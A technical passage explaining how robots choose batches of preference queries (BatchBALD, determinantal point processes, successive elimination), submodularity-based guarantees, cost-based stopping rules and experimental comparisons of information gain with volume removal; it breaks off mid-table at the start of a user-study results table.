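CRED's advantages were statistically significant, except for its lead in Tabletop accuracy over random motions. The random-motion method also used information gain, so the ratings suggest that the source of the motions affects how easy a question feels. But CRED also chose its scenes, so the study doesn't show that the motions alone caused the difference.

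Tung and colleagues told participants to prefer motions that kept the coffee away from electronics and the robot off asphalt. This gave them a true reward against which to score accuracy, but it tested only whether people could convey an assigned preference rather than their own. CRED also assumes that the same weights apply in every scene, so it would misrepresent the preferences of someone who minds asphalt only in heavy traffic. Tung and colleagues list computation as a limitation, because every proposed scene requires a new set of plans.

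### Checking a query before showing it

A high score does not guarantee a sensible question, whichever method produced the motions. A designer can run a few inexpensive checks first:

1. Look at ψ one feature at a time, and at its length. The length caps how reliably anyone can pick the better motion. If the designer wants an 80% chance to be possible for at least some people, ψ needs a length of at least 1.39.
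2. Compare ψ with those of earlier queries. A cosine near 1 means that the robot is asking much the same question again. A cosine near −1 means the same, because swapping the two motions reverses the sign of ψ.
3. Score the query again with fresh sample weights. The search picks whatever scored best on one set of samples, so part of a high score may be luck.
4. Play both motions at the speed and from the angle that the person will see. They should reach the goal if the task has one, stay within the robot's limits, and differ visibly in the features that ψ says are different. If they also differ in some striking way that no feature measures, the person may answer on that basis, and the robot will attribute the answer to the wrong weights.

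## Choosing several questions at once

A robot that asks one question at a time makes the person wait while it computes the next one. Bıyık and colleagues (2024) mention that participants in Palan and colleagues' user study raised concerns about the speed. To spread the computation over several questions, the robot can choose a *batch* of b queries from its current belief and collect all b answers before updating that belief.

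Batches also suit reward models that are slow to fit, such as Gaussian processes, because the robot refits the model once per batch rather than after every answer. Several people can answer the questions in a batch at the same time, provided they want roughly the same thing. For a household robot learning one person's taste, the only benefit is a shorter wait between questions.

The drawback is that the robot can't use the answer to one question in a batch to choose the others. For example, query B from the earlier sections separates candidates ω₁ and ω₂ from ω₃ and ω₄. If the person picks the first option, the best follow-up distinguishes ω₁ from ω₂, and if they pick the second, it distinguishes ω₃ from ω₄. A robot that waits for the answer can choose the right follow-up, but a robot that chooses the whole batch in advance has to find one that works in both cases or risk wasting a question.

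### How much two questions overlap

Two questions can each be informative and still tell the robot the same thing. To measure this, *BatchBALD* extends information gain to a whole batch:

I(ω; q₁, …, q_b) = H(q₁, …, q_b) − Σ E_ω[H(qᵢ | ω)]

The first term is the robot's uncertainty about the full set of answers. The second is the person's own uncertainty, summed over the questions. The sum is correct because the choice model treats the answers as independent once ω is fixed.

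The table gives the formula's values for pairs of queries, including a new query, D. The four candidates pick D's first option with probabilities 0.95, 0.05, 0.95 and 0.05, so D also splits them in half, but into different halves than B does.

| Pair | Sum of single scores | Robot's uncertainty | Person's uncertainty | Joint information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A asked twice | 0 | 2.000 | 2.000 | 0 |
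| B asked twice | 1.427 | 1.453 | 0.573 | 0.880 |
| B and C | 1.276 | 1.687 | 0.573 | 1.114 |
| B and D | 1.427 | 2.000 | 0.573 | 1.427 |

Question B alone gives 0.714 bits. If the robot asks it twice, the two answers agree about 90% of the time, so the second adds only 0.166 bits, mostly by guarding against a mistake in the first answer. If the robot asks D second instead, D adds its full 0.714 bits, because the answer to B doesn't help the robot predict the answer to D.

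The sum of single scores is the same for these two pairs. *Scalable Batch Acquisition for Deep Bayesian Active Learning* (2023) proves that the sum exceeds the joint information by the *total correlation* of the answers, a measure of how well the answers predict one another. When question B is asked twice, the total correlation is 0.547 bits, which the sum counts twice.

When questions overlap, choosing a batch by scoring each question individually can work worse than choosing at random. One test of BatchBALD used a set of handwritten digits with three noisy copies of each image. Batches of ten images scored individually trained a worse classifier than random batches did, while BatchBALD, which scores the joint information in a batch, still performed well.

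Choosing a batch by joint information can still repeat a question. In an example from *Big Batch Bayesian Active Learning by Considering Predictive Probabilities* (2025), BatchBALD fills a batch of two with the same point twice because answers at that point are noisy. If answers to B were noisier, with each candidate picking its preferred option only 60% of the time, asking B once would give 0.029 bits and asking it twice would give 0.057 bits in total. The repeat would add nearly as much information as the first asking.

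That is correct if the two answers are independent given ω. But a person who sees the same two motions again a few minutes later will probably remember their answer and repeat it. The robot would then count one answer twice, so the formula probably overvalues near-duplicate questions.

### What the 2018 batch objective means

Bıyık and Sadigh aimed in 2018 to choose the batch that maximises H(q₁, …, q_b | ω), the joint entropy of the answers conditional on ω. They compare this to *uncertainty sampling*, in which a learner asks the questions whose answers it can least predict. Taken literally, however, the formula measures the person's noise (the fourth column of the table), as does their wording for single questions. It would therefore rank asking query A twice above every other pair.

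Bıyık and Sadigh's argument requires the robot's predictive uncertainty, H(q₁, …, q_b) under the current belief, which is the third column. Given ω, the answers are independent, so their joint conditional entropy is the sum of the single entropies. Maximizing it would select the b queries with the highest single values, regardless of overlap. But Bıyık and Sadigh reject the assumption that the answers are independent and design most of their methods to avoid overlap, which shows that they did not mean the conditional entropy.

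The wording probably didn't affect their results, because they scored each query by volume removal, which ranks two-option queries in the same order as predictive uncertainty. But even under the corrected objective, asking A twice scores 2 bits, the same as asking B and D. The 2024 article by Bıyık and colleagues replaces this objective with joint information.

### Four shortcuts on seven points

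Finding the best batch by exact search is infeasible, because even 200 candidate queries allow about 2.25 × 10¹⁶ batches of ten. Bıyık and Sadigh therefore shortlist the queries with the highest individual scores, usually 200 of them, and pick a varied batch from these. They measure variety by the distance between the queries' feature differences ψ.

Suppose a shortlist has seven queries with two features each, and the robot wants three. The scores are invented.

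| Query | ψ | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2.1, 2.2) | 0.62 |
| 2 | (2.3, 2.2) | 0.60 |
| 3 | (2.5, 2.3) | 0.59 |
| 4 | (0.5, 3.5) | 0.50 |
| 5 | (0.9, 3.8) | 0.48 |
| 6 | (3.5, 0.5) | 0.52 |
| 7 | (4.0, 1.5) | 0.47 |

**Greedy selection** takes the three highest-scoring queries, 1, 2 and 3, which are almost the same question. Bıyık and colleagues warn in their APReL library paper that most of such a batch becomes redundant once the person answers one query.

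**Medoid selection** groups the shortlist into three clusters, {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5} and {6, 7}, and takes the *medoid* of each, the member closest on average to the others. Query 2 is the medoid of the first cluster because it lies in the middle. In the other two clusters, both members are equally central, so we assume the robot takes the one with the higher score. It therefore selects queries 2, 4 and 6. The robot uses medoids rather than cluster averages because there may be no pair of motions that produces the average ψ.

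**Boundary medoid selection** first discards every query inside the *convex hull*, the outline formed by a rubber band stretched around all the points. Queries 1, 2 and 3 are inside. The robot clusters the remaining four into {4, 5}, {6} and {7} and takes 4, 6 and 7. This is meant to spread the chosen queries further apart, but here it discards the three queries with the best scores and keeps two that are fairly similar.

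**Successive elimination** finds the two closest queries, deletes the one with the lower score, and repeats until three are left:

1. Queries 1 and 2 are 0.20 apart, so 2 goes.
2. Queries 1 and 3 are 0.41 apart, so 3 goes.
3. Queries 4 and 5 are 0.50 apart, so 5 goes.
4. Queries 6 and 7 are 1.12 apart, so 7 goes.

This leaves queries 1, 4 and 6. A query drops out only when a higher-scoring one is nearby, so the highest-scoring query always stays in the batch, as Bıyık and Sadigh's convergence bound requires. The two medoid methods can drop that query, and both do in this example.

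### Determinants as a measure of diversity

Successive elimination compares two queries at a time. A *determinantal point process* (DPP) is a probability distribution over whole subsets that gives varied subsets a higher probability. Bıyık, Anari and colleagues (2019), in *Batch Active Learning Using Determinantal Point Processes*, use a DPP to balance score and variety in a single number.

The robot first computes how similar each pair of queries is:

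Sᵢⱼ = exp(−‖ψᵢ − ψⱼ‖² / (2σ²))

This is 1 for identical queries and approaches 0 for distant ones. The setting σ determines how far apart two queries must be to count as different. The robot then multiplies each similarity by the scores g of both queries, giving a matrix L with entries Lᵢⱼ = gᵢ Sᵢⱼ gⱼ. The probability of a batch is proportional to the determinant of the part of L that belongs to its queries. For two queries,

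det L = g₁² g₂² (1 − S₁₂²)

The determinant is zero if the two queries are identical (S₁₂ = 1), however high their scores, and close to the product of their squared scores if the queries are far apart.

The determinant also has a geometric meaning for any number of queries. Each query can be represented as an arrow whose length is its score, with a small angle between the arrows of similar queries. Two arrows span a parallelogram, three span a slanted box, and the determinant is the square of that area or volume. It is largest when the arrows are long and point in very different directions. If one arrow lies in the plane of two others, the box is flat and the determinant is zero, so the determinant reflects overlap among three queries as well as between pairs.

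With σ = 1, the batches from the example compare as follows:

| Method | Batch | Total score | det S (variety alone) | det L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 1, 2, 3 | 1.81 | 0.0005 | 0.00002 |
| Medoids | 2, 4, 6 | 1.62 | 0.980 | 0.0238 |
| Boundary medoids | 4, 6, 7 | 1.49 | 0.713 | 0.0107 |
| Successive elimination | 1, 4, 6 | 1.64 | 0.978 | 0.0254 |

The goal is to find the *mode* of the distribution, which is the batch with the largest determinant. Finding it exactly is NP-hard, so the robot adds one query at a time, choosing whichever keeps the determinant largest. It begins with query 1. Adding query 2 would multiply the determinant by only 0.014, because the two queries are so similar, whereas adding query 6 would multiply it by 0.268. The robot adds query 6 and then query 4, which gives the same batch that successive elimination found.

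Bıyık and colleagues developed another way to search for the mode. In 100 trials per batch size, it matched or beat the one-at-a-time search 93% of the time for batches of 3 and 97% for batches of 20. They still used the one-at-a-time search in their main experiments because it was much faster.

Raising every score to a power γ adjusts the balance between score and variety. A larger γ gives the scores more weight, and a γ of 0 gives them none. In the 2019 tuning runs, the best γ was 4 for Fetch, 1 for the linear system and Tosser, and 0 for Driver. In Driver, the robot therefore used the scores only to draw up the shortlist and chose from it by variety alone. The differences were slight, and Bıyık and colleagues found it hard to say which value was best, which suggests that the shortlist had already removed most of the poor questions.

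All of these methods except greedy selection depend on the distance between ψ vectors. They treat ψ and −ψ as far apart, although these are the same question with the two motions swapped. A batch can therefore contain the same question twice and still count as varied. This could happen often, because ψ and −ψ are equally likely in a random pool. The published formulas do not correct for it. One fix for the DPP would be to add a second similarity term, computed with one of the two vectors negated, so that ψ and −ψ count as identical.

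*Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2025) avoids the problem by choosing batches with *optimal experimental design*, a branch of statistics about choosing measurements to estimate unknown quantities precisely. Its analysis tracks a matrix that starts as a multiple of the identity and gains a term ψψᵀ for every question. This term is the same for ψ and −ψ. The matrix describes how tightly the questions so far constrain ω in each direction. It depends on the questions but not on the answers, so a robot can update it while filling a batch. The drawback is that a question whose answer the robot could already predict counts as much as an uncertain one with the same ψ. In the paper's experiments, choosing batches this way performed about as well as the paper's basic algorithm while using far fewer questions.

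### What the simulations found

Three papers compare these methods on simulated robots, all with batches of ten. Only the last uses information gain.

| | 2018 paper | 2019 preprint | 2024 article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring rule | Volume removal | Volume removal | Information gain |
| Tasks | Linear system, Driver, Lunar Lander, Mountain Car, Swimmer, Tosser | Linear system, Driver, Tosser, Fetch | Driver, Tosser, Fetch, Lunar Lander, Swimmer |
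| Query pool | 500,000 | 100,000 | 500,000 |
| Test runs | 10 in the linear system | 100 reward functions per task | 100 reward functions per task |
| Simulated answers | Noisy in the linear system, otherwise perfect | Perfect | Perfect |

In the 2018 experiments on the linear system, alignment rose slowest with greedy selection, followed by medoids, boundary medoids and then successive elimination, which was fastest. The three methods that promote variety all beat greedy selection, and successive elimination beat medoids (p < 0.05). Bıyık and Sadigh call the other differences "somewhat significant" (p < 0.13), but they are not significant by the usual standard. Even the smaller p-values are probably too low, because the significance tests pooled nine points along the learning curve of each of only ten runs, and points on the same curve are not independent. In the other tasks, successive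 elimination stood out only in Mountain Car and Tosser.

The 2019 preprint has firmer statistics because it uses one alignment value per reward function, taken after 30 questions. The DPP method beat all four heuristics in every task (p < 0.05), except that it tied with successive elimination in the linear system. Bıyık and colleagues had tuned γ, a setting the older methods lack, for each task on a separate set of 100 reward functions.

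In 2024, Bıyık and colleagues removed that advantage by fixing γ at 1 and setting σ by a simple rule. They asked 60 questions per reward function (90 in Lunar Lander, which has six features) and compared the area under each alignment curve. The DPP method came first in every task except Lunar Lander (p < 0.005), where successive elimination won. Successive elimination was the best of the four heuristics in all five tasks. The leading methods ranked much the same after the scoring rule changed, so the benefit of variety does not seem to depend on whether the robot uses volume removal or information gain.

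They also tried to maximise joint information directly, using *simulated annealing*, a search that makes random changes and sometimes accepts a worse batch to avoid getting stuck. It did worse than the DPP method in every task, and worse than successive elimination in every task except Driver, where the two performed comparably. The search could run only as long as the slowest of the other methods, so these results don't show that joint information is a poor objective.

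The comparison leaves out BatchBALD's search, which repeatedly adds the query that most increases joint information. This search always reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible value. Ten two-option questions have only 1,024 possible sets of answers, so with a shortlist of 200 and 1,000 sample weights, building the batch would take about 400 million multiplications, roughly as much work as scoring the whole pool once. The search would also detect mirror-image questions without any correction.

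Experiments with perfect simulated answers provide limited evidence about the scoring rules, because hard questions do no harm when the user never errs. Only the experiment on the 2018 linear system included noisy answers, and it did not test information gain.

The 2024 batch methods took an average of 2.9 to 3.7 seconds per question. The method that generated questions one at a time took 36 seconds in Driver and 146 seconds in Swimmer, and it could not produce Fetch questions in a reasonable time. As in 2018, the slower method also used continuous search instead of a pool, so batching accounts for only part of the gap. With batching, the waiting comes all at once. At three seconds per question, a person waits about half a minute before each batch of ten, then answers the questions without a pause.

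The DPP method clearly outperformed both one-at-a-time and random questions during the first four minutes of learning. Its advantage over one-at-a-time learning was less general when measured by the number of questions, and came from tasks such as Lunar Lander and Tosser, where the continuous search failed. Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that the robot would learn more from each question if questions were selected one at a time from the same pool, but they considered this too slow.

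Tests of different batch sizes, on the linear system in 2018 and on Driver in 2024, showed the expected trade-off between computing time and the number of questions. Both papers suggest starting with small batches and enlarging them later, since the first answers are the most informative. The robot could then use them sooner.

### Ten people, 150 questions per task

Bıyık and Sadigh also tested batches on people. Ten participants aged 18 to 53, none of whom had used the simulators before, each answered 150 questions in Driver and 150 in Tosser. The robot chose the questions in batches of ten, using successive elimination with volume-removal scores.

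In Driver, participants were told to aim to drive safely and efficiently, and most of the learned weights were similar. Two people differed: one preferred hitting the other car to leaving the road, and the other regarded some collisions as near misses, acceptable for the sake of speed. The robot remained less certain about these two people's weights. After about 70 questions, the learned reward produced sensible driving.

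In Tosser, participants could aim for either basket, and the robot needed about 100 questions. Three people preferred the nearer basket. Most of the others wanted the farther one, but some rated a long miss above a hit in the nearer basket, because the miss was at least an attempt at the basket they wanted. Another group answered less consistently because they did not know how to judge an object that landed between the baskets. None of the four features identifies a basket, so the robot could represent a preference for the farther one only indirectly, for example by giving more weight to distance thrown, which would also favour long misses.

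The study shows that people can answer 300 questions and that the learned weights reflect some real differences between people. It did not compare the method with another, and Bıyık and Sadigh judged convergence by watching the resulting motions. The 2024 article reports the same study, so its evidence for the DPP method and for batches scored by information gain comes entirely from simulated users.

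## Guarantees and stopping rules

A greedy robot picks each question for its immediate score, without planning ahead. A designer may therefore want to know how much worse it can do than a robot that plans perfectly, and when to stop asking questions. The published answers to both rely on submodularity, a form of diminishing returns.

### Diminishing returns

Suppose every set of items has a value. The value is *submodular* if adding an item to a small set helps at least as much as adding it to a larger set that contains the small one. The floor area covered by a set of sensors is an example, because a new sensor covers less new floor once others are in place. In 1978, Nemhauser and colleagues proved that if a submodular value never falls as the set grows, choosing k items greedily achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best value possible with k items.

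That result applies to sets chosen in advance, but the robot sees each answer before it chooses the next question. *Adaptive Submodularity* (Golovin and Krause, 2010) extends the idea to this case. A value is *adaptive submodular* if the expected benefit of an item never rises as observations come in, whatever they are. For information about ω, ordinary submodularity requires this only on average over the possible answers.

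A small example shows the difference. Four candidates for ω are equally likely, and people answer without mistakes. Each entry is 0 if a person with those weights would pick the first motion and 1 if they would pick the second.

| Candidate | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ω₁ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ω₂ | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| ω₃ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| ω₄ | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The value of asking Q2 depends on what the robot has already learned from Q1:

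| Value of Q2 | Before Q1 | After the answer 0 | After the answer 1 | Average after Q1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information gain (bits) | 0.811 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Volume removed, original scale | 0.375 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.125 |
| Volume removed, as a share of what is left | 0.375 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |

Information gain is submodular here, because the average gain from Q2 falls from 0.811 to 0.5 bits. It is not adaptive submodular, because the answer 0 raises the gain from Q2 to 1 bit. That answer rules out ω₃ and ω₄, and Q2 splits the remaining two candidates evenly.

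Volume removal passes the stricter test, but only on the original scale, where the whole belief started with a mass of 1. On that scale, it always passes for two-option questions. If m₀ and m₁ are the volumes that would remain after each answer, the expected removal is 2m₀m₁/(m₀ + m₁). This grows with either volume, and earlier answers can only shrink the volumes, so they can't increase a question's expected removal. A guarantee is possible because the volumes aren't rescaled, which also lets trivial queries score so well.

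Golovin and Krause proved that if a value is adaptive submodular and no item is expected to lower it, a greedy plan of ℓ steps achieves at least 1 − e^(−ℓ/k) of the expected value of the best adaptive plan of k steps. The guarantee is 63% when both plans have the same number of steps, and 95% when the greedy plan has three times as many. It weakens gradually if the search for each question is imperfect. A robot that always finds a question with at least half the best available score needs six times as many steps as the best plan for the same 95% guarantee.

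Adaptive submodularity can also save computation. If scores can only fall, an old score is an upper limit on the current one, so the robot can rescore the most promising questions first and stop once a new score is higher than all the remaining old ones. This made Golovin and Krause's greedy algorithm roughly 4 to 40 times faster on two sensor-selection problems. The shortcut is unsafe with information gain, because a question near the bottom of the old list may now be the best.

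### The guarantee for volume removal

Sadigh and colleagues proved a guarantee of this kind for volume removal in 2017. As Bıyık and Sadigh restate it, greedy querying removes at least 1 − ε times as much volume as the best adaptive strategy if it gets ln(1/ε) times as many queries. When ε is 0.05, ln(1/ε) is about 3, so the greedy robot may need about 30 questions to remove at least 95% of the volume that the best strategy removes with 10.

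For batches of b queries, the bound rises to b ln(1/ε) times as many queries. With batches of ten, the robot may need 300 queries instead of 30. The proof relies on the highest-scoring query always staying in the batch and pessimistically assumes that the other b − 1 queries remove nothing, so real batches should do better than the bound.

The bound is little help in choosing a batch method. It gives greedy selection and successive elimination the same guarantee, although they learned at very different speeds in simulation, and it doesn't cover the two medoid methods.

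For their guarantee, Bıyık and Sadigh also assume that sampling causes no error and that the search finds the best query. But under the softmax model, a trivial query is among the best, so a perfect search could choose one. The group later attributed volume removal's success in practice to imperfect searches.

### Removing volume without learning

If a robot shows a person two identical motions ten times, each answer halves the unnormalised belief everywhere under the softmax model. After ten answers, only 1/1,024 of the volume is left, but the robot has learned nothing because the relative probabilities have not changed.

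No strategy, even an adaptive one, can remove more volume in expectation than asking ten trivial questions. Ten two-option questions have 1,024 possible sequences of answers, and the volume left after each sequence equals the probability the robot assigned to it at the start. The expected volume left is therefore the sum of the squared probabilities, which is at least 1/1,024. Ten trivial questions reach this minimum, so a robot that asks them satisfies the guarantee.

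A robot that asks ten decisive questions, each halving the candidates, removes the same volume but learns almost ten bits. The guarantee is the same for both robots. Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge in their 2020 article that because the volume is unnormalised, the result "does not say much about the learning performance".

### The theorem that disappeared

In 2019, Bıyık and colleagues claimed a similar guarantee for information gain. They wrote that if the queries come from a finite set and sampling errors are negligible, the greedy sequence is at least 1 − ε times as informative as the optimal sequence after log(1/ε) times as many iterations. They argued that the 1978 result applies because mutual information is submodular and never falls as queries are added. They listed "the same theoretical guarantees" among the ways information gain matched volume removal.

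In their 2020 article, Bıyık and colleagues drop the theorem and say that information gain has no theoretical guarantees because it is submodular but not adaptive submodular. The passage doesn't mention the earlier claim. Bıyık repeats this position in his 2022 thesis.

The withdrawal was right if "optimal sequence" means the best adaptive plan, which is the benchmark in the volume-removal guarantee. But we can show that a weaker version of the theorem holds, with the greedy robot compared to the best list of k questions fixed before any answers arrive. Whatever the robot currently believes, the whole list can add at most k times the expected information gain from the best single question, because the questions can overlap but, on average, cannot make one another more informative. Each greedy question therefore closes, on average, at least 1/k of the remaining gap between the robot's expected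 gain and the list's, so k greedy questions achieve at least 63% of the list's expected gain.

The best adaptive plan can be much better than the best list. In the example with four candidates, any list of two questions gives 1.5 bits. A robot that asks Q1, then Q2 after a 0 or Q3 after a 1, always identifies the right candidate, gaining 2 bits. The greedy robot finds this plan because Q1 has the highest gain at the start. Greedy questions can therefore work well even when the guarantee doesn't hold, but we then can't use it to rule out bad cases.

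Golovin and Krause describe the general form of such cases as "treasure hunting" problems, in which groups of items jointly encode where the treasure is, so a greedy search may assign no value to reading any single item. They also suggest that replacing the original objective with a related one that is adaptive submodular may help in noisy active learning.

### Subtracting the cost of a question

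Every question takes up some of the person's time and patience. Bıyık and colleagues give each query a cost c(Q), which can reflect how long the person takes to answer, how many similar questions they have already seen, or how hard the question is to interpret. The robot then looks for

max over Q of [ I(ω; q | Q) − c(Q) ]

The robot asks the winning question if this net value is zero or more, and otherwise stops. At a constant cost of 0.1 bits, for example, it would ask query C from the earlier sections, which gains 0.562 bits, but not the kitchen query worked by hand, which gains 0.050 bits.

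The subtraction only makes sense if the cost is also in bits, so the designer has to decide how many bits a second of a person's time is worth, which the theory does not determine. A designer who would use up to 20 seconds of a person's time to gain 0.1 bits should set the cost of a ten-second question at 0.05 bits.

Golovin and Krause instead have the robot pick the question with the highest ratio of benefit to cost. Suppose one question gains 0.6 bits at a cost of 0.3, and another gains 0.2 bits at a cost of 0.05. Subtracting cost from benefit ranks the first higher, at 0.3 against 0.15. The ratio ranks the second higher, at 4 against 2, which suits a fixed budget because several low-cost questions may fit into the budget for one high-cost question.

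Volume removal has no equally simple stopping rule, and Bıyık says that adapting the result to it "is not trivial". The difficulty appears with the trivial query, which removes half of the remaining belief every time. If removal is measured as a share of the remaining belief, a robot with any cost below 0.5 would never stop. On the original scale, successive trivial queries remove 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and so on, so at a cost of 0.01 the robot would stop after six questions having learned nothing.

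### The interpretability cost and the simulations

One of the costs that Bıyık and colleagues tested is the interpretability penalty mentioned earlier, which favours questions in which a single feature stands out:

c(Q) = c₀ − (largest |ψᵢ| − second-largest |ψᵢ|)

Here c₀ is a constant. The cautious rider's first pair differed only in closeness, by 2 units, so its cost is c₀ − 2. The second pair has ψ = (−2, −1, 0, −3), so its cost is c₀ − 1.

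The formula mixes units. One unit of lead for the largest feature difference counts as much as one bit, the most that any two-option question can provide, so interpretability can easily outweigh information. If a query in the pool has a lead larger than the constant c₀, its cost is negative. Information gain cannot fall below zero, so it always exceeds that cost and the robot never stops.

Bıyık and colleagues chose c₀ by simulation. For each of 100 simulated users, they found the first point where three successive alignment values were within 0.02 of each other, and recorded the c₀ that would make the net value zero at that question. They averaged these values and tested the average on 100 new users in the linear system, Driver, Tosser and Fetch. They then repeated the experiment with a constant cost, c(Q) = c₀, so that only the number of questions mattered.

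In all four tasks and with both costs, the robot stopped with a near-optimal total of information gain minus cost, so the rule can find a sensible stopping point for its own objective. This is weaker evidence that the learned reward is good enough, because three similar alignment values can also mean that the robot has stalled at a poor estimate. The tuning also requires the true weights, which are available only for simulated users. The published results don't compare the rule with asking everyone the same well-chosen number of questions, so the benefit of deciding when to stop for each person is unknown.

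### A gap in the stopping proof

Bıyık and colleagues claim more than a good heuristic. Their theorem states that the robot should stop if and only if the best net value is negative. The proof that stopping is right has three steps:

1. The information from a series of future questions is the sum of what each adds to the answers before it.
2. By submodularity, each question adds no more than it would if the robot asked it now.
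3. Every question would lose if the robot asked it now, so the whole series loses too.

The second step holds when the series of questions is fixed in advance. If the robot chooses later questions based on earlier answers, it can pick a question that an earlier answer has made more valuable. The step then requires adaptive submodularity, which information gain lacks.

The four candidates from the start of this section provide a counterexample, which is ours rather than the papers'. Let Q1 cost 1.01 bits, and Q2 and Q3 cost 0.82 bits each.

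| Plan | Information (bits) | Cost | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 alone | 1 | 1.01 | −0.01 |
| Q2 or Q3 alone | 0.811 | 0.82 | −0.009 |
| Q2 and Q3 | 1.5 | 1.64 | −0.14 |
| Q1 and Q2, or Q1 and Q3 | 1.5 | 1.83 | −0.33 |
| All three | 2 | 2.65 | −0.65 |
| Q1, then Q2 after a 0 or Q3 after a 1 | 2 | 1.83 | +0.17 |

Each question on its own costs more than the information it gains, so by the theorem the robot should stop. Every fixed list of questions also costs more than it gains, as the proof implies. But the adaptive plan in the last row gains 2 bits at a cost of 1.83. If the robot had asked Q1 anyway, it could have followed either answer with a question that gains 1 bit at a cost of 0.82, so by the same rule it would have continued.

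With a linear reward, three questions that each vary a different feature can produce any pattern of answers, so the example doesn't depend on an unusual one. It also holds when people make mistakes. If they answer wrongly 5% of the time and the costs are again just above the gains from single questions, the adaptive plan is still about 0.15 bits ahead.

The theorem also fails when every question has the same cost, as in the simulations. Suppose ω₁ and ω₂ have probability 0.2 each, ω₃ and ω₄ have probability 0.3 each, and every question costs 0.98 bits. Q1 gains 0.971 bits and the other two questions gain less, so the robot stops. The adaptive plan gains 1.971 bits at a total cost of 1.96, which is slightly better than stopping.

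Bıyık keeps the if-and-only-if claim in his thesis, in the same section where he notes that information gain isn't adaptive submodular. The other half of the theorem is sound. If some question has a positive net value, asking it is better on average than stopping immediately.

### When the rule is still useful

The theorem holds without change if the robot must choose all its remaining questions before it sees another answer, as when it decides whether to send one final batch. It also holds if no sequence of answers could make any question's net value positive, because no later question would then be worth asking either.

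A robot with a large pool of queries and a constant query cost probably comes close to meeting the second condition. A pool of 500,000 queries usually contains one that already splits the current belief well, so an answer can do little to improve the best available split. As the belief narrows, the candidates' predictions for every pair of motions also become more similar, and the gains shrink. The rule is riskier with a small pool of specialised questions, with costs that vary widely, or early in learning, when one answer can change which questions are useful.

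A robot can guard against stopping too soon by looking one question further ahead. Before it stops, it considers the question with the best net value, computes its updated belief for each possible answer, and scans the pool again under each one. For a two-option question, this takes two extra scans. In the counterexample, the robot would start with Q2 and find that Q3 becomes worth asking after a 0. That plan gains 1.5 bits at an average cost of 1.435, so the robot would keep asking. It would still miss the better plan that starts with Q1, and the check could also miss longer plans.

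## Comparisons in simulation and user studies

Neither rule has a guarantee on how fast the robot learns, so the case for information gain over volume removal depends on experiments. Bıyık and colleagues ran the main ones in 2019, first on simulated people and then on real ones, and described them again with a few extra details in their 2020 article.

### A hundred simulated people per task

For each of four tasks (the linear system, Driver, Tosser and Fetch), the simulations used 100 true weight vectors drawn at random from the unit sphere, each representing one person. The robot learned each person's weights four times, using each scoring rule with and without the answer "About Equal", for a total of 1,600 learning runs.

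In every run, the robot chose its questions from a pool of 500,000 random pairs of motions, and the simulated person answered according to the choice model. Bıyık and colleagues measured alignment after each answer.

Alignment rose faster with information gain than with volume removal in all four tasks, whether or not the person could answer "About Equal". Allowing that answer helped volume removal a great deal, but it remained slower. Bıyık and colleagues report standard errors for these curves rather than significance tests, but most of the errors are too small to see on the plots, so the difference is probably not due to an unlucky draw of 100 people. Information gain also did better when a continuous search replaced the pool.

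It is harder to judge how closely the simulated people resemble real ones. They answer according to the same formula that the robot uses to predict their answers, so they make exactly the mistakes that information gain assumes. If people made mistakes equally often on every question, volume removal and information gain would rank two-option questions in almost the same order.

However, part of the advantage would probably remain with a different kind of user. The softmax model treats an answer about two nearly identical motions as almost pure noise, so the robot barely changes its belief in response, even if the person never makes a mistake.

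The simulated people also often have unrealistic preferences. Half of all random weight vectors in Driver reward getting close to the other car, and only one in 16 has the same signs as a sensible driver's on all four features. The average result therefore describes how well the robot learns arbitrary rewards. A robot that started with a reasonable guess about drivers would have less to learn, and the gap between the rules might be larger or smaller.

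The comparison also tests volume removal only with softmax probabilities, so it does not show how information gain compares with volume removal scored by the shortcut curve, which the earlier experiments may have used.

### Counting wrong answers

Bıyık and colleagues measured how easy the questions were by counting how often the simulated person picked the motion with the lower reward. Volume removal led to more of these wrong answers than information gain, and the difference was clearest in the early questions.

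The 2019 paper also compares information gain with random selection, and information gain's questions were only slightly easier to answer. Since they were much easier than volume removal's, volume removal must have picked harder questions than random selection did. That accounts for most of the difference in ease between the two rules.

A calculation from the choice model shows how strongly the length of ψ affects mistakes. It assumes four features and a person whose weight vector has length 1 and points in a random direction.

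| Length of ψ | Wrong answers |
|---|---|
| 0.28 | 47% |
| 2.8 | 26% |
| 5.6 | 15% |

The middle row gives the typical length of ψ for a random pair after Bıyık and colleagues rescaled the features. If the features were roughly Gaussian, about 100 pairs in a pool of 500,000 would have a ψ no longer than 0.28. Sampling error makes volume removal favour these pairs when it picks its first question. Information gain instead starts with the longest ψ, which would explain why it avoided so many early mistakes.

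Volume removal's questions become harder for the person to answer as the robot learns. Once the robot has narrowed its belief about the person's reward function, it can predict the answer for any pair with a large reward gap. The answers it still can't predict are for pairs that the person finds about equally good.

Bıyık and colleagues write that fewer wrong answers in the early questions lead to faster learning. The experiment doesn't isolate this effect, because a longer ψ both reduces mistakes and makes each answer more informative.

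Allowing "About Equal" consistently reduced the number of wrong answers, but some of that reduction follows from the choice model. In the model, at a reward gap of 1, wrong answers fall from 27% to 12%, but correct ones also fall from 73% to 50%, because many people now answer "About Equal". Among those who still pick a motion, the share who pick the wrong one falls only from 27% to 19%.

### Fifteen questions from each rule

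Bıyık and colleagues then recruited 15 people (eight women and seven men) for Driver and Tosser, and 12 (six women and six men) for a physical Fetch robot. They simplified the Fetch task for this study by having the robot move straight to its final position instead of following 19 separate control inputs, and by removing average speed, leaving three features.

Each experiment followed the same steps:

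1. The participant ranked the features, which the researchers described in plain language.
2. The robot asked 30 questions, 15 chosen by each rule, in random order. Participants did not know which rule had produced a question, and they had to pick one of the two motions.
3. After each question, the participant rated the statement "It was easy to choose between the trajectories that the robot showed me" from 1 to 7. They also said whether they could tell the two motions apart.
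4. At the end of Driver and Tosser, the participant saw two new motions. One was the best motion under the reward learned with information gain, and the other was the best under the reward learned with volume removal. The participant rated how far they agreed that the first fitted their preferences better.

Every significant difference favoured information gain:

| Measure | Test | Driver | Tosser | Fetch |
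|---|---|---|---|---|
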